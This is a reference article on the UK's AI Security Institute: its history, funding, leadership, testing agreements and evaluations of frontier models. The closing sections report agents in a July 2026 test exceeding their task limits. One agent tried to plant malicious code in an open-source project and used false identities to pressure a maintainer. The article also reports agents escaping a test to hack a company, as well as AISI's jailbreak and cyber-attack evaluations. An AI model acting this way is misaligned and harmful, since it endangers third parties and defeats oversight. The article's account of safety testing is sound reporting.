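# The UK AI Safety Institute, its renaming as the AI Security Institute, and Joseph Bambridge's POLITICO coverage

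## The institute and the journalist

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests the most capable artificial intelligence systems, often before their public release, and studies how to make them safer. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it on 14 February 2025. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

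Joseph Bambridge is a journalist at POLITICO, a politics and policy news organisation, and has worked on its coverage of UK technology policy. That beat includes AISI's funding and leadership, the access that AI companies give it to their models, and its change of name.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different job. Sunak and his technology secretary announced the taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are AI systems that learn from massive data sets, and the best-known examples at the time were the large language models behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In the UK government's press release that month, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers made the taskforce responsible for accelerating Britain's own capability in this kind of AI. They wanted the country to build and adopt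 safe systems, so the brief included both safety and industrial ambition from the start.

The emphasis moved over the summer, and on 7 September 2023 the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told the UK Parliament about the change in a statement that covered both the economic promise of the most advanced models and their potential safety risks. The institute replaced the taskforce two months later. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the new institute would take on the safety research and testing, while DSIT would keep the policy functions of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. AISI therefore did not inherit the task that ministers had put first in April.

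Sunak announced the plan for an institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, on 1 and 2 November, governments and AI companies discussed the risks of the technology. Countries that attended, including Britain, signed the Bletchley declaration. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, the signatories agreed that there was an urgent need to better understand AI's risks, including loss of control, in which people could no longer oversee or restrain an AI system. A week after the summit, Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, gave the government's account of it in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), repeating Sunak's argument that the country had to tackle the risks of AI to seize its benefits.

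Sunak launched the institute as the summit closed. He also confirmed a deal for it to test AI models before their release, as Landi (2023) reported that evening in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*. Sunak said the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework". According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, the deal was voluntary, and Sunak thought that binding requirements would probably be necessary in time but that the moment called for moving quickly without laws. The institute was launched little more than six months after the taskforce was announced. Successive governments have continued to postpone binding requirements.

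When the institute launched, the United States, Singapore and the AI company Google DeepMind had agreed to work with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers presented the launch as making the taskforce permanent, and the taskforce's research team became the core of the institute's staff.

### Frontier models, testing and access

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the institute, acknowledges that the term is disputed and does not limit AISI to frontier models. The institute could also examine a narrow system, designed for a specific task, if it had a high potential for harm. Its scope included both models that anyone can download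 and models that companies keep behind access controls.

*Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model before its developer releases it. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, liken it to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. The comparison fits the timing, since the aim is to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. It fits the consequences less well, because a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market after a bad trial, and AISI has no such power over models. In the founding paper, the government said it did not intend to certify any system as safe and left all release decisions to the companies. It defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass mark or conditions for release.

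Testing of this kind needs the developer's cooperation, because an unreleased model is normally kept on the developer's own computers. An *access agreement* is a voluntary arrangement under which a company lets AISI test its models. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce earlier in 2023, and in the institute's founding paper the government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute, so that its researchers could carry out "unhindered" evaluations. Seeking access does not guarantee unhindered evaluations, since even a company that has promised access still chooses which model to hand over, and when. Voluntary arrangements can still give AISI access that few others get. Cavanaugh and Singer report that in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic, an American AI company, gave early access to its Mythos models.

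### The founding policy paper

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented the institute's founding paper to Parliament in November 2023. The UK government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI that few had foreseen. This aim is modest in one respect, since a government can know about a danger and still fail to prevent it. The paper argued that ministers could not write good rules for AI while they understood it less well than the firms selling it.

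The government gave several reasons for the state to do the testing itself. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also required sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, such as the knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. The paper also stressed the value of evaluators independent of commercial pressure.

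The government initially gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It described evaluation in the most detail, listing four areas for the early tests.

- **Dual-use capabilities.** Testers would measure how far a model could help a malicious person, for instance with cyber-crime, biology or chemistry, the acquisition of weapons, or large-scale disinformation.
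- **Societal impacts.** This area took in psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions.
- **System safety and security.** Here the testers would attack the safeguards themselves, with methods ranging from automated or hand-made attacks on a whole system to close examination of single components.
- **Loss of control.** The question was whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene. The institute might also track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones.

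The government warned that evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a system can do or establish that its safeguards work. One of its proposed research projects was about what it called the evaluation-capability gap, where testers underestimate a system because they have not found the way to draw out its full abilities. AISI's tests can therefore provide good evidence that a system has a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

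That is partly why the institute also had a research function. Its proposed projects included secure ways to adjust a model using sensitive data, techniques for finding bias in training data, and safety research that industry was neglecting. The institute has since published some of its tools. The AI Security Institute's website lists Inspect, an open-source testing platform released so that researchers elsewhere can run and build on its evaluations.

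The third function addressed the difficulty developers had in sharing information. They had no clear channel for telling government what they knew, and competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The government thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. It also considered a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. The institute would house the secretariat for an international report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, more than 100 experts have worked on it with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments.

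### Societal harms in the original remit

Societal harms, such as bias, misinformation and manipulation, were prominent in the founding paper. The term excludes harms from weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The UK government began its account of the dangers with misuse, then immediately described chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions, promoted skewed or radical views and given biased advice. It added that realistic but false content could erode public trust in information. In her foreword, Donelan distinguished risks that were already harming people from others whose existence was "more contentious and polarising".

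The government planned this work differently from the other areas. A tester can ask a model before its release whether it will explain how to make a poison, but effects on democracy or people's mental health appear only once many people use a system. The government therefore expected part of the work to take place after release, drawing on usage data and incident reports. It named outside bodies whose work the institute should build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* described the institute's remit as ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most unlikely but extreme risk.

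Even then, the line between dual-use capabilities and societal impacts was unclear. The paper lists persuasion and disinformation under dual-use capabilities, as things a malicious actor might do with a model, and manipulation under societal impacts. An experiment on whether a chatbot can change people's political opinions could have gone under either heading. A later government could therefore drop the "societal harms" label without ending all the work, or do little of the work while keeping the label.

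The paper defined *AI safety* as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined *AI security* much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal from them. Both were in scope. Under these definitions, a chatbot that gives biased advice or helps a terrorist is a safety problem, not a security one. The word "security" in the institute's current name therefore has a broader meaning than the government gave it in 2023.

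### A research body without statutory powers

AISI "is not a regulator", according to its founding paper, and would not determine government regulation. A regulator can typically demand information, set conditions and punish those who break them. AISI can advise a company about a flaw or ministers about a danger, but it relies on them to act.

Parliament did not legislate to create the institute either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, traces the institute to a ministerial decision and rates its legitimacy as "strained", partly for that reason. It also identifies a gap in accountability, because no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release. Since no Act fixes AISI's name, remit or place in Whitehall, ministers can change them without legislation, as Starmer's government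 did with the name in 2025 and Burnham's did with the parent department in 2026.

The alternative is a *statutory footing*, meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament. An Act could give AISI legal powers, but it could also establish the institute in law and still leave testing voluntary. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body and would consult on legislation, according to the House of Lords Library. In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session. In December Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs that she was thinking more about specific areas for action than about one all-encompassing bill.

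Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted that the government's programme for the next session, set out on 13 May 2026, covered cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition but contained no standalone AI bill. Outside government, the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a law that would make pre-deployment testing, which is voluntary under Sunak's deal, compulsory for general-purpose systems and let regulators intervene when a model poses serious risks.

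### Joseph Bambridge at POLITICO

*Politico launches new Pro subscription product on UK tech policy* (Tobitt, 2023) reported that POLITICO would start a UK technology policy service for paying policy professionals on 27 February 2023, some weeks before Sunak announced the taskforce. A London team would produce a morning newsletter, news alerts and articles. Oscar Williams, previously technology editor of the *New Statesman*, was to oversee the service, with Tom Bristow and Vincent Manancourt as reporters. Tobitt did not name Bambridge among the team.

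Bambridge's name does appear a year later, in *Rishi bides his time on AI*, a February 2024 edition of the Morning Technology newsletter that OpenUK hosts on its website. Manancourt wrote the edition with Bristow and Laurie Clarke, and they thank Williams, Bambridge and the production team in the closing credits.

The credit shows that Bambridge contributed to POLITICO's technology newsletter at that time, but it doesn't give his job title. His name appears beside that of Williams, who ran the team, and apart from the three writers. That would fit an editing role, but a line of thanks is weak evidence for one. The credit doesn't link him to any particular item, so it gives no basis for attributing that edition's reporting on AI policy to him. It also doesn't show when he joined POLITICO or which articles he has written.

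This reference does not draw on the text of Bambridge's articles, so it provides no basis for judging their accuracy or framing. Its account of AISI is based on official documents, research publications and other journalists' reporting.

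## Funding and leadership

AISI depends on ministers for its funding and its existence. Since 2023 they have increased its funding and kept it open through two changes of prime minister. In that time AISI has had three directors, and in 2026 several of its best-known staff left or stepped back.

### The budget

The taskforce's £100 million from April 2023 remained the headline funding figure for almost two years. The UK government claimed in AISI's founding paper of November 2023 that it was investing more in the safety of advanced AI than any other nation. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (January 2025) still put AISI's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. AISI may have received only part of that sum, because the taskforce's brief had been wider.

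The next large commitment came in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, set departmental budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT would receive £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI in the economy and public services, including £240 million for AISI. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same years, it averages £60 million a year.

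Secondary accounts often give a figure of about £50 million a year, which looks slightly low for the current period. The £60 million is an average, and the actual sum could vary considerably from year to year. In the memorandum explaining its 2026–27 budget, DSIT (2026) did not list AISI among its main areas of spending. It put AI under a heading that also covers broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, with £147.8 million for day-to-day spending and £451.1 million for capital. Nobody can work out AISI's annual budget from those totals. DSIT also warned that allocations might change during the year as ministers reallocated unspent money. The Spending Review is good evidence that ministers expected AISI to last until 2030, but they remain free to cut its share.

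The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from May, gives a larger figure of £360 million but no period for it. This is almost certainly a total over several years, since the £100 million and the £240 million add up to nearly as much. The reporters compared it with the roughly $10 million that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, would receive in 2026. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares several years of British funding with one year of American funding. AISI receives about £60 million a year, around eight times the US center's £7.5 million.

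Other governments also spend far less than the UK. Canada committed CA$50 million to its institute over five years and Australia A$29.9 million over four, while Singapore invests S$10 million a year. Each comes to less than £10 million a year. However, AISI lacks legal powers, whereas the European Union's AI Office can request information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

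AISI also has to compete with AI companies for staff. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reported that many had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages to do what some called a government "tour of duty". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count this recruitment among AISI's main successes. Because a tour of duty is temporary, though, these recruits may not stay. AISI also funds outside research, and by June 2026 it put these grants at more than £15 million.

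### Building the team

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023, when the institute was still a taskforce. He had been an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, and he sold his stake after taking the job. This cost him a large potential gain, as Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for $900 billion. The sale removed the most obvious conflict of interest at the top of the institute, but AISI still has a more general one, because it hires from the companies it examines and its staff may later want to work for them.

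In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth recalled that DSIT had employed just one AI researcher when he arrived. By February 2024 there were 23 technical researchers, with a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to the trade association techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). techUK highlighted two new research directors. Geoffrey Irving had worked at Google DeepMind on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was to lead the work on societal impacts.

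Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the ethics of algorithms, left the same month, a departure techUK called notable. The AI researcher David Krueger was also reported to have left. techUK did not say why Chowdhury left, so her departure is poor evidence of a dispute over the institute's direction. Summerfield's arrival also gave the institute a senior researcher dedicated to societal impacts.

In May 2024 Hogarth announced that the team had more than 30 technical researchers and that Jade Leung, who had joined the previous October, was now chief technology officer. His external advisory board included security officials well before the institute changed its name. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, served on it with Yoshua Bengio.

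Later estimates of the institute's size vary. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Four months later, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* said the institute had grown from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years. The two sources may have counted different groups of people.

### A director from GCHQ

AISI's founding director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 he left that job to become DSIT's interim director general for AI. His official biography lists AISI among his responsibilities in the new post.

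Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director that autumn. The government did not announce the change at first. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* broke the news, and AISI confirmed it after the publication asked. Transformer said the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described it as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

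Beaumont's career is only indirect evidence of what AISI's researchers did under him. In May 2026, when he was still in charge, they were studying how AI might manipulate people's behaviour and whether models recognise tests and act differently as a result, the latter a classic question in AI safety. MLex's account was better supported on security than on safety, since appointing a director from GCHQ did bring the institute closer to the intelligence agencies.

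In August 2025, a few weeks before Beaumont arrived, Starmer made Leung his AI adviser while keeping her in post at AISI. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, she reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and her tasks included helping the country "unlock the benefits" of AI. The appointment gave AISI an unusually direct route to the prime minister. It also meant that one of the people in charge of looking for dangers in AI had a second job that included promoting it.

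### Irving's reasons for leaving

Irving, who had risen from research director to chief scientist, announced his departure in 2026 in *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research there. He called AISI his favourite job to date and said he would continue to advise it.

His job had broadened over two years. At first he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest advising most of AISI's research teams. He said the work depends on how far a risk has developed. Companies have built safeguards against people using chatbots to make biological weapons, for example, so AISI can try to break them. When it began research on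 keeping control of AI systems that might work against their operators, no developer had defences, so its researchers had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind.

When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the most computing power and the deepest access to models. He now calls this "a bad take". He argues that some research does need that access, but that company teams tend towards a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and independent organisations can try others. He thinks AISI's work is sometimes valuable because AISI is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people.

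That claim concerns intellectual independence from companies. On independence from ministers, Irving was mostly encouraging. He said friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased because the institute's results had earned it more freedom. As evidence of influence, he wrote that he helped in his first few days with the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. But much of the influence he described took place behind the scenes, where outsiders cannot check it. He also had reason to speak well of the institute, since he was keeping an advisory role and used the post to invite experienced researchers to apply for his job. His account makes it unlikely that he resigned in protest, but it can't rule out disagreements he chose not to make public.

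### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham broke up DSIT as soon as he became prime minister in July 2026. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department took over the Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety and policy on misinformation. Responsibility for AI moved to the centre of government. The government wrote in a fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, it named the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet instead, in the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The two destinations overlap, because the new office contains 10 Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and Cabinet.

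The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, which has a different job from the taskforce of 2023. Burnham put it in charge of the government's whole AI strategy, with an emphasis on economic growth and better public services. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister. The taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Ilott became its senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The government announced AISI's move separately from the taskforce's remit and did not describe the institute as part of the taskforce. It is unclear whether AISI answers to the taskforce in practice.

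Ministerial oversight of AISI changed less than the departmental structure. Narayan had been the junior minister responsible for AISI since September 2025, under Liz Kendall as technology secretary. He kept the AI brief and responsibility for AISI after the reorganisation, and Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that he would now attend Cabinet. However, he divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and there is no longer a technology secretary above him.

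Dunlop called the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She argued that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation. DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and digital policy, which three departments would now find much harder. She also did not think that moving AI to the centre would necessarily speed up its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to transform them from the Cabinet Office. That precedent applies better to the AI Taskforce than to AISI. A testing body does not need to persuade every department to change its computer systems, and it may well benefit from being near the prime minister and national security officials when it finds something alarming.

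The move makes AISI more prominent but not more independent. It now sits in an office that exists to serve the prime minister's priorities, and a later prime minister could move it out as easily as Burnham moved it in. Parliamentary scrutiny has also become more complicated. On 3 August the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to three departments about the reorganisation (*Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). The government did not give AISI's budget after the move in either of its July announcements.

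### The current leadership

Henry de Zoete has been AISI's director since August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment and Beaumont's return to GCHQ after less than a year as interim director. De Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024 and, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, led the work of setting up the institute. He has spent much of his career working for politicians. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. His appointment under a Labour government suggests that support for AISI crosses party lines.

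Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and then held several senior posts at AISI, most recently deputy director of its research unit, although UKTN presented him as a newcomer from DSIT. He provides much of the continuity in the new team. On 30 November the institute's website published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and described both men as AISI's directors. The page's footer still placed AISI in DSIT, four months after Burnham announced the department's abolition.

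Hogarth was still chair in May 2026, and Leung has since become vice-chair. The government announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that she would give up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime ministerial adviser at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She would also advise the AI Taskforce on security and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy with AISI's executives for two years, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October.

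In January 2025, when Donald Trump's election had put the American institute's future in doubt, TIME suggested that AISI's unique selling point might be its stability. Since then, its funding has been more stable than its senior team. Those who left gave personal or professional reasons, and Irving and Leung both kept advisory roles, so the departures are not evidence of a revolt, but they leave de Zoete with senior technical posts to fill. When the government announced Leung's new role, it promised to appoint another prime ministerial adviser on AI but did not name a new chief technology officer for AISI.

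## Access to models and testing agreements with AI companies

AISI has never had a legal right to see an unreleased model. In April 2024 POLITICO reported that many AI companies had not given the institute pre-deployment access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures for evaluations.

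AISI's publications from that spring offer mixed evidence on whether companies gave it early access to their models. In February it announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. It published its first technical results in May, but these came from tests in April of models that were already publicly available. AISI may well have tested an unreleased model from one company while others withheld theirs, but outsiders could not use those results to check whether companies had kept their 2023 promise of priority access.

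### From joint tests to safeguards

On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes announced an agreement to test models jointly and share research and model access. This partly addressed Clegg's complaint, since a company could now satisfy two governments with one round of testing. The AI Security Institute's blog lists two joint pre-deployment evaluations from later that year, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November, and one of OpenAI's o1, published in December. Both companies were therefore willing to let the institutes test unreleased models, although they had no obligation to do so again.

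AISI also began working with companies on their safeguards, the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with something dangerous. Its researchers tell the developer which attacks succeeded so it can fix the weaknesses. In September 2025 AISI published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, and reported that it worked against the best-defended systems.

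In an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*), the government told MPs that AISI's findings led to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. It did not list the changes, so outsiders can't judge how large they were.

### How AISI obtains and tests a model

Once a developer has chosen a model to share with AISI, the two must agree on how much access testers will get. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer would. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two.

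AISI sometimes gets considerably more access to a model than a customer does. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes it as a trusted testing partner that can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking. This helps narrow the gap between what tests measure and what a model can do, because a filter can hide an ability without removing it.

The researchers then run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from AISI's other systems. They test for misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control, as the founding paper planned. Sometimes they test an unfinished version. In November 2025, for example, AISI published alignment results for a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

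AISI can have little time to test a model. At a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July 2026, published by Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard gave two examples. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards worked in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed testing window. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. They could both be right, because AISI can run a fairly full set of tests without examining the exact version that the public receives.

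The developer sees AISI's findings and may include some in the safety document it publishes with the model. Narayan told the committee that AISI also shares what it learns with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI publishes some results itself, but Parliament has no regular list of the models AISI has tested. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a January 2026 exchange in which an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI pre-deployment access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing.

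Ministers have disclosed more when they had good news. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the government volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Because the government confirms access selectively, it is hard to identify a company that has refused it.

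### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

The simpler kind was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. AISI grades these tasks from non-expert to expert. On the harder grades, it averaged five runs and let each model use up to 50 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

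Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

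With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, assuming the attempts were independent. The average number of steps completed is probably a better basis for comparing models, because it also counts progress made in unsuccessful attempts. Both figures may understate what the model can do, since its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit.

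The network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once given access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the equipment, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

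A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on The Last Ones could partly be luck, given the small samples. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that test before. AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. It cut the figure to 4.7 months in February, then found that the newest models were improving faster than that, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At this pace a test result can be out of date within weeks, so AISI needs repeated access to a model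 and its successors.

### Companies that work with AISI

AISI has announced arrangements with at least five companies. In July 2026, Narayan said the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table includes only models that AISI, ministers or MPs have publicly named.

| Company | Arrangement | Models AISI tested or received before release |
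|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary collaboration on testing and model security | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos and Fable models |
| OpenAI | Voluntary collaboration on testing and model security | o1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Research memorandum, December 2025 | Gemini 3 |
| Microsoft | Partnership on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience, May 2026 | None named |
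| ElevenLabs | Partnership on the security and social effects of AI voices, February 2026 | None named |

These arrangements are of different kinds. The partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes voice systems, is about research, as is much of DeepMind's memorandum. Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with the government on public services is a separate agreement. Meta and xAI are missing from the table, but this does not prove that they have refused access, since the government declined to answer when an MP asked about them.

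### The July 2026 test incident

AISI's deep access to models makes its tests informative but also riskier. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. The models were running as AI agents, which work through a task by themselves over many steps. AISI had given them open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

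In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source software project and used false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

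AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents what they must not do online, and a mistake in the instructions led some to believe they could not solve the task in the intended way. This only partly explains their behaviour, because agents also broke the task's limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell how far the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

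AISI designed the test and published its own mistakes, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its rules. These facts count against the affair having been a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' models, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun to introduce live monitoring and said it would work with the evaluation group METR on an independent review. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

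Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that AISI had left his request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). He had made the request for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so his letter is evidence of poor responsiveness and not of a cover-up. On 13 October his committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI, and then heard from the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

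In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan the wider question of whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter concerned a different incident that month, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By late October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

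### The promised bill

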